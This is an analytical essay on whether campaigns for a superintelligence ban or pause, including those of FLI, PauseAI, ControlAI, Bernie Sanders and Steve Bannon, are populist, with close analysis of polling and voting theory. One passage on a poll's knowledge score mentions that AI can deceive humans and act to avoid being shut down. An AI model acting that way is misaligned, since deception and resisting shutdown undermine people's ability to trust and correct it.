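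The Future of Life Institute also puts the complaint about authority to the companies as a question. It asks AI laboratories "Is it democratic?" in a list with questions about what would make them pause and whether they are liable for harm. Asking such questions treats the companies as able to give a good answer, though the people asking may doubt they will get one.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI, a network of mostly volunteer activists, wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. On its values page, PauseAI says the halt should last until people know how to do the work "safely and under democratic control", and it lists "Humanity first" among its values. Humanity includes AI executives, so the slogan excludes nobody. Elsewhere on the site, PauseAI accuses Google DeepMind of breaking promises to the public, a serious charge about conduct that readers can check against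 what the company promised and did.

PauseAI's protesters are blunter. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic described a video of a protest where people chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were "reckless". The critic had also said that PauseAI called executives evil, but conceded that they might have misremembered after another commenter pointed out that the evidence didn't show this. Calling someone reckless criticises how they treat a risk, and a well-meaning person can be reckless.

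After attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, PauseAI called such violence morally wrong. It also wrote, in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, that it believes respectful conversation will lay the foundations for a pause. Any campaign has strong reasons to say this after a violent attack, so the post is weaker evidence of the group's attitude than its members' demands when they march. In London about 500 of them, by PauseAI's count, called on the heads of AI companies to join them in publicly backing a pause.

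Activists disagree about how to talk about the people building AI. PauseAI, the international organisation, withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. In the online discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter asked whether a high risk of extinction, if knowably true, should lead to "a true moral judgment about the people who advance AI capabilities". The commenter also asked whether the movement had room for both a conciliatory and a confrontational wing, as in a "good cop, bad cop" routine.

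A campaigner can believe that superintelligence would probably kill everybody, and that its developers are badly mistaken, without regarding them as wicked. Campaigners may be tempted to condemn them, because people who built it knowing that it would probably kill everybody would look worse than any banker. But that argument depends on what developers believe. Some think the risk is low. Others think it is high but believe that a less careful company would build the technology if they stopped.

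ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, says less about executives' character. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada says that "multiple competing efforts" to build superintelligent AI are under way and asks the government to negotiate an international prohibition. When the group does mention company leaders, it tends to cite them in support of its case. On the page that includes its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group says that "even AI company CEOs themselves" warn of extinction. The word "even" suggests that the warning is more credible because it goes against the speaker's interest, an argument that depends on the executives being sincere.

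ControlAI's methods also suggest that it is not hostile to politicians as a class. It writes to them one by one, which a group that thought politicians had betrayed the people would probably not do. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, and that the outreach relied almost entirely on cold approaches.

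### Sanders and the "Big Tech oligarchs"

Senator Bernie Sanders combines the two complaints more than any campaign group does. In his Senate speech of 22 June 2026 (Congressional Record 2026), he made both, sometimes within a few lines of each other. He was arguing for a moratorium on data centres and public ownership of AI companies, a few months before he announced his bill to ban superintelligence.

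| Sanders's words | Would the complaint survive if the executives were good people? | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "no input from the people of our country" | Yes | Legitimacy |
| "behind closed doors by a handful of Big Tech CEOs" | Yes | Legitimacy |
| "a corrupt campaign finance system" | Yes | An institution |
| "stolen by the wealthiest people on Earth" | Mostly, since he objects to the lack of permission and payment | Conduct |
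| "billionaires seeking to maximize their power and profit" | Partly, since people can seek profit without malice | Motive |
| "only concerned about more wealth and more power for themselves" | No | Persons |

The last line is a moral claim about people. Sanders attributes a single selfish motive to a whole group, and he could hardly know that each of them has it. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim. Without it, he would still be saying that a few companies are deciding everyone's future without asking, and his proposals would follow just as well.

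The word "corrupt" can mislead anyone who searches speeches for populist language. Sanders applied it to the way the country pays for elections. He explained the lack of AI legislation by saying that the industry is ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars against any member of Congress who supports regulation. He was blaming that incentive, although members who give in to it may be cowardly.

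Sanders's word "stolen" is closer to the Omaha platform, which also described the rich as taking the product of other people's work. He meant that companies had trained their models on books, songs, journalism and online posts "without permission", and he cited Altman's own remark that the models learned from humanity's collective experience. His remedy is milder than the accusation. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the public would own half the stock of the largest AI companies, with a seven-member commission voting its shares, and the existing owners would keep the other half. This looks more like a claim to a share of the proceeds than a demand to punish anyone.

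The word "oligarch" can express either complaint. Its older sense, one of a few people who rule, describes power. Since the 1990s it has also suggested someone who got rich through corrupt connections. Sanders used the word long before he took up superintelligence. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, noted in April that Sanders had recently moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs". AI executives are therefore the latest target of his older hostility to the very rich. The phrase "The People vs the Oligarchy" in the same article is Hayward's own, and crediting it to Sanders would make him sound more populist than his words do.

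In a Senate speech in late 2025, Sanders asked whether "this elite group" believed they had "the divine right to rule", according to Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’*. His sarcasm is mainly about legitimacy, since divine right was a theory of why kings were entitled to rule, though the question also insinuates arrogance. He also complained in the speech that these men were shaping the future "without any democratic input or oversight".

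When Sen. Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, his office described it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders called it "irresponsible for society" to let the companies proceed, which puts some of the blame on everyone else. People could face up to 20 years in prison and firms a "corporate death penalty," but these penalties would apply to anyone who broke the law after it passed.

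The people in Sanders's speeches also have few of the moral qualities that Mudde's definition requires. In June he said that workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists and communities should decide the future of AI. He described them as robbed and ignored, but he didn't say they were wiser or more honest than executives. His speeches therefore partly portray a bad elite but do little to portray the people as morally good.

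### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that FLI organised in a Washington ballroom. Steve Bannon spoke directly after him. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Besides politicians, the event drew Hollywood actors, religious leaders and the parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

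Sanders mostly talked about legitimacy and danger. The public, he said, "has had virtually no input into the AI revolution". He accused Congress of being asleep at the wheel under both parties and called the president's ignorance embarrassing, so politicians came across as negligent or badly informed. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared AI development to racing towards a cliff. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him telling the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie".

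Bannon's complaint overlapped with his. He said that technology leaders had money and power but not the public's trust, and that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both remarks concern who depends on whom. But he also criticised the executives' character, saying "Their arrogance is overwhelming". Arrogant people are not necessarily wicked, so this line alone is weak evidence of moral antagonism.

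In *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published in The Harvard Salient, Bannon told Chung and Steele that much of the Republican establishment was "controlled opposition", meaning that it only pretended to fight the other side. He said of the 2008 financial crisis that "they lied, and none were held accountable". He also accused "the oligarchs" of invoking China so that the government would bail out their companies instead of breaking them up. Bannon accuses the elite of lying and betrayal and praises the "common man and woman", so he describes both a bad elite and a good people. He is the clearest populist among the prominent supporters of the consent demand, and his interviewers called him a self-described one. Still, most of his accusations are about American politics in general, and AI is a recent addition.

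His harshest words at the Assembly were about China. He wanted to cut the country off from American chips and remove "all Chinese nationals" from the laboratories. This hostility is towards foreigners, not an elite, so it counts towards neither part of the test. Sanders, by contrast, wanted a treaty with Beijing.

Supporters' moral language can also be directed at something other than people. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told a meeting convened by Sanders that it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit" because of China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. "Evil" is a stronger word than any in FLI's two texts. Tegmark applied it to a practice, but a listener could reasonably conclude that he was also condemning the leaders of the companies that profit from it.

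Donald Kendal of the free-market Heartland Institute was surprised to agree with Sanders. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he describes the real divide as "citizens versus the systems built to control them". This sets citizens against systems rather than people, although "built to control" implies that someone designed the systems for that purpose. Kendal distrusts governments as much as corporations and wants constitutional limits on both. That is an old liberal concern about concentrated power, and he would presumably still have it if kinder people were in charge.

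### Are the campaigners an elite themselves?

Critics can reply that campaigners who complain about a powerful few are themselves part of an elite. The statement's signatories include Nobel laureates, a duke and duchess, and the businessman Richard Branson. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) showed photographs of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* refers to "celebrity signatories" and discloses that FLI, itself richly endowed, donates to Transformer's publisher. Sanders has sat in Congress since 1991, and Bannon used to be a vice-president at Goldman Sachs.

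None of this stops them from being populists, because the ideational definition depends on what someone says about the people and whom they claim to speak for, not on their wealth or connections. Ignatius Donnelly had already served in Congress when he wrote the Omaha preamble, and Silvio Berlusconi owned television channels.

In Bannon's Harvard interview, Chung and Steele asked him what it meant that a self-described populist had just received several standing ovations at a university often associated with the elite. He answered that most of the audience probably came from middle-class families "with middle-class values". In effect, he counted Harvard students among the people rather than the elite because of their values, whatever their prospects. A populist can do this because he draws the boundary between the two groups on moral grounds, so status can matter little.

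In a note above the statement, FLI says it wants to make known how many "experts and public figures" oppose a rush to superintelligence. The names of laureates and celebrities are meant to impress readers, so the statement appeals to the judgement of prominent people, which a populist would normally distrust. This makes the statement look less populist, though critics of celebrity petitions may not be reassured by its reliance on prominence.

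The campaigns may also seem hypocritical, since nobody elected a rich institute like FLI to shape the future any more than they elected the AI companies. But FLI can only buy advertisements and lobby, and others make the decision. A company that built a dangerous superintelligence would impose the result on everyone. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when it concerns election spending. Sanders attacks the industry's super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections, but part of the movement against uncontrolled AI has one too. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that AI-risk groups and Sanders's allies sometimes back rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee's backers included a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson.

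### Executives who want to slow down

Some of the accused elite now agree with part of the campaigners' case. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

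This makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between the people and the elite. Two days after the essay, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should police safety. At least on the danger, the heads of two leading laboratories agreed more with the campaigners than the country's elected leaders did.

But they agreed much more about the danger than about who should decide. The employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a ban, and none of Amodei's three steps gives the public a vote. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction has good reason to welcome these proposals, but one who thinks companies have no right to decide can remain dissatisfied without thinking Amodei is lying.

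Many campaigners treat people from the AI industry as allies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees endorsed Sanders's bill in September, and the Los Angeles Times reported their support alongside his own warnings. The Future of Life Institute lists Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, among the first four signatories on the declaration's page, with Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and Susan Rice. A movement that regarded AI executives as a corrupt class would be unlikely to advertise his signature. His presence is weaker evidence of how the coalition sees other executives, since populists have often welcomed defectors.

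Suspicion of the industry's motives is common enough that campaigners have had to address it. PauseAI's *FAQ* includes questions about why the group protests against companies that say they want regulation, and whether those companies promote extinction fears "to manipulate us". *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues that the warnings are probably sincere. Leaders of specialised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about extinction, while most heads of the largest technology firms, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, have dismissed or played down the risk. If the warnings were an industry strategy, more of the industry would presumably be using it. This is a reasonable argument against a sector-wide conspiracy, but a particular company could still benefit from sounding worried. Safety advocates also have an interest in believing the executives,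 because the executives' warnings are some of the most useful support for their case.

Sanders accepts AI executives' warnings about the technology but doubts that they are acting on them. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, urging them to "stand by your words" and pause, and telling them it was "not too late to avoid disaster", according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). By 3 September his office said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause under certain conditions and that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. His position is coherent, because an executive can sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it for money or to stay ahead of a rival.

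At the Assembly, three days after Amodei's essay, Sanders challenged the companies' leaders to stop funding super PACs against candidates who support serious limits on AI. They could meet both this demand and his call for a pause. If they did, they would still be rich and unelected, and his complaint about authority would stand, but he would have much less reason to call them insincere.

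## Do the campaigns treat the public as one people with one will?

A campaigner can think AI executives are greedy, or even wicked, without believing that everyone else agrees with her. The other three parts of the test are about the people rather than the elite: a unitary people, rule by the general will, and an exclusive claim to represent the people. The two texts FLI published for others to sign contain very little of any of these. FLI's press releases contain more, because its leaders have presented opinion polls as the verdict of the American public and, once, of humanity.

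### Who belongs to the public

Populists count only some of the public as the real people. The 2025 statement asks for public buy-in without making that distinction, and a campaigner who speaks of humanity includes everyone.

A speaker can include everyone in the public and still treat it as unitary by assuming that all its members want the same thing. That assumption is partly reasonable here, since nearly everybody has an interest in not being killed by superintelligence. But people who share that interest can disagree about how much risk to accept, and in return for what. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which reports a poll that FLI released with the statement, 58% of American adults thought that ending disease, ageing and death would be a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A person with a fatal illness could sensibly accept a risk that a healthy person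 of the same age would refuse.

The Future of Life Institute's word "pro-human" comes closer to dividing the public, because it implies that some people are against humans. According to its *New Poll* (2026), American voters want a future that is "pro-human in nature". This claim is based on a question that asked voters to choose between two long descriptions of how to govern AI. Eighty per cent chose the one with firm human control, privacy rights and accountable companies, and 10% chose the one with fast progress, few barriers and safety through engineering and testing. Nothing in the second description is hostile to humans, and a voter could have picked it because she thought faster progress would save lives.

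Still, political movements often choose names like this. The names "pro-life" and "pro-choice" don't make either side of the American abortion dispute populist. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* warns about an "influential fringe", but it does not say that this fringe, or anyone who likes fast AI progress, falls outside the people or should lose their vote.

### The polls that FLI cites

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, conducted the October 2025 poll online between 29 September and 5 October, surveying 2,000 American adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description was accompanied by examples, a note that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build such AI, and one sentence giving the views of both proponents and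 critics. Respondents rated lists of benefits and risks and chose how such AI should be developed.

Transformer reported that 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and a further 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Together they make up the 64% that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI contrasts them with the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", which it equates with support for the status quo.

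The 5% figure understates the other side. Bryson Gillette classified 16% of respondents as "bought in", a group that also includes people content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Ordinary commercial development arguably describes the status quo better than maximum speed does. Another 16% were classified as "ambiguous". A fairer summary of the poll would be 64% against 16%, with a fifth in between or unsure.

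Max Tegmark, FLI's president, widened the gap further when he said, according to Hardin, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people whose answers were ambiguous and the roughly 11% who accepted normal business processes. His sentence may be literally true, because someone can want superintelligence without wanting a race, but most listeners would wrongly take it to mean that Americans are nearly unanimous.

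The poll also did not test the demand for consent, because the answers counted in the 64% mention safety and control but not public agreement. The blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, still summarised the result as 64% agreement with it, right after quoting both of the statement's conditions.

FLI's second poll did cover both conditions. It asked 1,004 likely voters to rate the principle that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, "with strong public support". Forty-five per cent strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed, which FLI reports as 69% to 9%. The poll was conducted through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. FLI did not name a polling firm in its write-up. The question wording and full results are in the Future of Life Institute's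 *AI Principles* (2026).

This question combines a prohibition with two conditions for ending it, so a voter who cared about safety but not about public support had no way to say so. FLI did not define superintelligence beforehand, and a larger share of respondents were unsure about this principle than about any other on human control. Respondents also had nothing to weigh the principle against, and people tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable. In the same poll, about two-thirds or more agreed with many of the principles.

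One of those principles, that decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life should require "democratic support", bears directly on consent. Sixty-six per cent agreed with it and 10% disagreed, which is some evidence that Americans want to be consulted. Yet on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's polling summary, printed with the declaration, reports only that 69% want it "prohibited until proven safe" and does not mention public consent.

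### What other surveys have found

Most of the comparable surveys come from September 2026, when researchers and executives at AI companies were publicly warning about the technology. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Public First, polling for Politico, asked adults in six countries whether to pause or continue work on more powerful AI. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and the Ukrainian-language Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the range across all six.

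| Pollster and date | Who answered | What they were asked about | For restraint | For going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bryson Gillette with FLI, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% | 16% |
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree and the public supports it | 69% | 9% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
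| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pausing or continuing work on more powerful AI | 48% | 31% |
| The same poll in all six countries | Over 2,000 adults in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US | The same question | 45–51% | 31–40% |

More people chose restraint than speed in every row, but the lead depended heavily on the question. When FLI asked voters how much they agreed with a single principle of restraint, the lead was 60 points. When Public First asked people to choose between two arguments, the lead was 17 points, with fewer than half of Americans wanting a pause and 22% saying they didn't know. Wording had a similar effect in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked a fairly neutral question and found 51% support for a pause on AI research, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61%.

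Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The question was about companies, so the 58% could include people who would be happy for a government to build it.

Politico's poll also shows a partisan split that is obscured by FLI's description of a "bipartisan consensus". Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, and almost half of them thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if that meant taking risks. But 63% of Republicans backed the Sanders–Casar bill in the Data for Progress poll, so the split may depend on whether the question makes people think of foreign competition.

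Surveys about AI in general suggest that many people hold hopes and fears at once. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes American adults as having "mixed views" of its implications. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Yet Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September. Campaigners mostly want AI tools to continue, so this doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to treat general worry about AI as support for any ban.

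The most careful study, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), measured trade-offs instead of agreement. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Those that put safety first had a 12-point advantage, which means people chose them roughly 56% of the time. That figure isn't a share of the population, because each choice also depended on the other two features. The regulations also concerned workplaces, policing and warfare rather than superintelligence. Still, the result suggests that people do prefer safety, but by a much smaller margin than FLI's eight to one.

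Lundgren and Tallberg's results also make it hard to speak for humanity. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

The study also provides a rough test of the populist idea that the people and the elite are opposed. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, as a populist might expect, but they still favoured it. They also preferred government control to company control more strongly than others did.

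### What a poll about an unfamiliar subject can show

Few people had a settled opinion about superintelligence before a pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents answer questions on which they have no real view, and that their answers change almost at random when they are asked again. Describing the issue first can help, as in FLI's first poll, but then the answers partly reflect the description. Respondents to that poll read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take months or even weeks, which many researchers believe and others doubt.

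FLI replies that better-informed people want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down. Safety advocates warn about both, so the score may partly measure exposure to their warnings. Support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) and people working in AI (52%). They might be better informed, or they might have a stake in the industry.

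Shallow opinions are less of a problem for the consent demand, though, because someone who has never thought about superintelligence hasn't agreed to it. Even if half the respondents made up their answers on the spot, the polls are good evidence that strong public buy-in does not exist today. They are weaker evidence that the public has considered a ban and wants one. Campaigners need only the first conclusion to argue that companies are going ahead without consent, but FLI's talk of mandates depends on the second.

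### Riker's argument against a popular will

William Riker used "populism" to mean that policy should follow what the people want as a single body. Even if pollsters could measure opinion perfectly, he would still have denied that a majority vote reveals what the people want in this sense. Majorities can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. In the following invented electorate, voters rank three options: a permanent ban on superintelligence (B), waiting until it is safe (W), and building it now (N).

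| Share of voters (invented) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | B | W | N |
| 33% | W | N | B |
| 32% | N | B | W |

In a vote between a ban and waiting, the ban wins by 67 to 33, because the build-now voters prefer it to waiting. Waiting beats building now by 68 to 32. But building now beats the ban by 65 to 35, even though the first two results would suggest the opposite. Whichever option the government chose, about two-thirds of the public would prefer another.

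Political scientists call this a cycle, and it gives power to whoever decides the order of voting. If legislators first vote between a ban and waiting, and then between the winner and building now, they end up building now. Whichever pair they start with, the option left out of the first vote wins. Riker thought that an outcome could therefore be an accident of procedure, and that nobody could tell when it was, since voters may also misreport their preferences for tactical reasons. He still valued elections, because they let people remove officials. But on his account, it would be meaningless for a politician to say that the vote had revealed the will of the people.

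The best-known reply comes from the economist Duncan Black, who identified in 1948 a condition under which cycles cannot happen. If the options can be put in a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, then, ties aside, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The options here seem to form such a line, from a ban (the most cautious) through waiting to building now (the least cautious).

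The 32% in the example don't fit on the line because they want to build superintelligence now but would rather ban it forever than wait. If they all ranked waiting second, it would beat the ban by 65 to 35 and building now by 68 to 32, and the cycle would disappear. It would be enough for slightly more than half of them to switch, since the ban needs more than 15 percentage points from this group to beat waiting.

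Some people might really hold this odd ranking. An investor might want certainty either way, and a libertarian might think that a long wait would leave a few governments in charge of the technology. But such people are unlikely to make up half of everyone who wants to build now.

Gerry Mackie also disputes Riker's evidence. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he reexamined historical votes that Riker had presented as cycles, including some from the American conflict over slavery, and argued that Riker had misjudged the politicians' preferences. He concluded that real cycles are rare and that voting is usually a reasonable guide to what people want.

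Black's assumption that opinions fall along a single line looks likelier than Riker's for the choice between a ban, waiting and building. In FLI's 2025 poll, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed and 34% wanted it developed only once it was safe. The middle respondent is in the 34%, wherever on the line one places the 16% who were ambiguous. A single line could also explain why only 30% chose "never" in 2025 while 68% backed a bill with a permanent ban in 2026. If most people who would rather wait also prefer a ban to building now, they would choose waiting when offered all three options and support a ban when it is the only restraint offered. This is only a plausible explanation, because the polls had different samples and questions, and opinion may have changed between them.

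The line becomes less convincing when voters also care about who builds superintelligence. Someone might oppose OpenAI building it but support an American government project, especially if China had one. Black's result doesn't cover voters who are weighing two separate questions, and the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that majority voting can then produce almost any outcome. A referendum on one clear proposal might avoid this problem, but whoever wrote the proposal would have considerable influence over the result.

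Even where Black is right, he does not show that the public has a general will. Waiting would win because most people prefer it to each alternative, although for many of them it is only second best. The 30% who want a permanent ban would lose, and so would those who want to start now. This is enough to justify majority rule, but it doesn't mean that the majority is a people with one will, so a campaigner can reject Riker's scepticism without being a populist.

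### Consent as a condition, or as a verdict

The campaigners' choice of allies counts against the idea that they imagine a unitary people. Hardin advertises the statement's signatories as "politically diverse", and the declaration's drafters claim unity only on the conviction that AI should serve humanity. The Project Liberty Institute, one of the organisations behind the declaration, added a public note that the provisions on liability and competition need more work. Populists also form mixed coalitions, as Perón did, so diversity alone proves little. But Mudde's populist thinks of the people as alike in what matters, and it is difficult to spread that idea while publicising that Bannon and Susan Rice disagree.

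The 2025 statement also makes public buy-in a condition that the public could refuse to meet. A leader who already knew what the people wanted would not need such a condition, since in Müller's account populists treat a vote as ratifying what they have already declared. FLI asked independent researchers to run more polls like its own, which would be a strange request from anyone who thought the popular will was settled.

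This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because nobody has said what level of support would meet the condition. FLI called the 64% in its 2025 poll a "strong consensus". If 64% against developing superhuman AI is a strong consensus, 64% in favour ought to count as strong buy-in. Until campaigners set a figure, they could always reply that support was not yet strong enough, and they would be judging the public's answer themselves.

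The best evidence that the campaigns assume a general will is the language they use about the polls. FLI ended its account of the 2025 results by describing a "clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders", and it used nearly the same words in 2026. The 2025 launch release, which Hardin wrote, describes the statement and an American poll as evidence of a "growing global consensus". Anthony Aguirre goes furthest, claiming in the same release that FLI had asked humanity and that humanity finds the development of these systems unacceptable. FLI had polled 2,000 Americans, about a third of whom wanted superhuman AI, were ambiguous about it or were unsure, but he presented the result as one answer from humanity.

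Election winners often claim mandates, usually with narrower margins, so the word "mandate" alone is weak evidence of populism. The poll also fits badly with rule by the general will, because it suggests that the public wants others to decide. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the leading choices were scientific organisations and national regulators. Aguirre's remark treats the public as one people with one opinion, but FLI has not proposed that this opinion alone should determine policy.

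### Does anyone claim to be the only voice of the people?

No campaign group or politician behind the consent demand has claimed to be the only one representing the real people, or said that those who want superintelligence aren't part of the real people. Hundreds of organisations signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including PauseAI, ControlAI, FLI and many unions, churches and small companies, which makes it hard for any one of them to claim that it alone represents the people. Sanders and Casar put their proposal before Congress, where their opponents can vote it down and have so far left it in committee.

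Tegmark overstated the size of the majority when he said "95%", but he acknowledged that there was a minority, and FLI published the share who disagreed with each of its principles. His claim may therefore be misleading without being populist in Müller's sense.

Bannon comes nearest to treating the public as one people with one will. He accuses much of the Republican leadership of only pretending to oppose the Democrats, which denies that his rivals in the party honestly represent their voters. But he made this accusation before he took an interest in superintelligence, and he has not extended it to ordinary people who like AI.

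The campaigners have had little reason to claim that they alone speak for the people, because the polls have favoured them. In Müller's account, populists reveal themselves when they lose, by appealing to a silent majority or blaming corrupt institutions. If a future poll found that most Americans favoured building superintelligence, campaigners would probably point out how much AI companies spend on lobbying and elections. That might be a fair criticism of how people had formed their opinions. But if campaigners concluded that those opinions did not count and that the real public still agreed with them, they would be making the exclusive claim that their texts have so far avoided.

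## Does the demand for scientific consensus make the campaigns less populist?

Under the 2025 statement, even a unanimous public could not lift the prohibition on superintelligence while scientists remained divided about its safety. Someone who thought the will of the people should decide policy would be unlikely to write such a rule, so the demand for scientific consensus does make the campaigns less populist. But it makes less difference than one might expect, because populists sometimes rely on experts too and rule by experts shares some of populism's faults.

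### The people's will and expert knowledge

Populists justify a decision to its opponents by saying that the people want it, while technocrats, who favor rule by experts, say that experts have concluded it is right. These justifications conflict whenever a majority wants something that experts consider a mistake.

The political scientist Daniele Caramani compared populism and technocracy in his 2017 article *Will vs. Reason* and contrasted both with party government, in which parties with different programmes compete for office and voters can remove the winner. Voters expect a governing party to respond to their wishes, but also to act responsibly, which may mean refusing something the country can't afford. Populists accuse parties of ignoring voters' wishes, while technocrats accuse them of giving in to those wishes.

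Caramani also found that populists and technocrats have much in common. Both assume that society has one common interest, which somebody can identify by knowing the people or by studying the problem. If so, parties have little to compete about. Populists tend to see rival parties as careerists who stand between the people and the government, and technocrats see them as bargaining over a question that has a correct answer, so neither sees much need for an opposition. Voters also find it hard to hold either to account, since a populist leader claims to know the people's will already, and an expert's authority doesn't come from votes.

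In Italy, technocracy arguably strengthened populism. After a debt crisis brought down Silvio Berlusconi's government in 2011, the economist Mario Monti formed a cabinet of unelected professionals. At the next election, in 2013, Beppe Grillo's Five Star Movement won about a quarter of the vote by attacking the whole political class.

Citing scientists therefore doesn't show that a campaigner accepts disagreement. The FLI's 2025 statement is better evidence, because it requires both scientific consensus and public support before the prohibition is lifted, so either group can keep it in place. Someone who believed in a single common interest would need to consult only the people or only the experts, whichever could see it. In Caramani's account, populists and technocrats both want fewer obstacles between the right answer and the government, and this rule adds one. The drafters may simply have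 wanted a prohibition that was hard to lift, but their rule still leaves room for the public and the scientists to disagree.

The consensus condition also has a technocratic side. It requires scientists to agree that development "will be done safely", which involves judging how much risk is acceptable. Scientists might be able to estimate that a project had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, but they can't determine from computer science whether that is low enough. By agreeing that the project was safe, they would be deciding part of a question that campaigners say belongs to the public. FLI also doesn't specify which scientists count, and many of those who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

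### Populism about science

Some populists treat scientists as part of the elite. During the Brexit campaign, the politician Michael Gove said that the public had "had enough of experts". In *Science-related populism*, Mede and Schäfer (2020) quote the remark as an example of hostility to experts that political definitions of populism don't fully capture. They built a new definition by adapting each part of the ideational definition of populism to science.

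In science-related populism, the people are "ordinary people" who share values and ways of thinking, and whose virtue lies in common sense, everyday experience or even gut feeling. The elite is academic, made up of universities, research institutes and individual experts with the authority to establish what is known. Science-related populists consider this elite morally inferior, and may accuse scientists of pursuing their own careers, following an ideology, or looking down on people who reason from experience.

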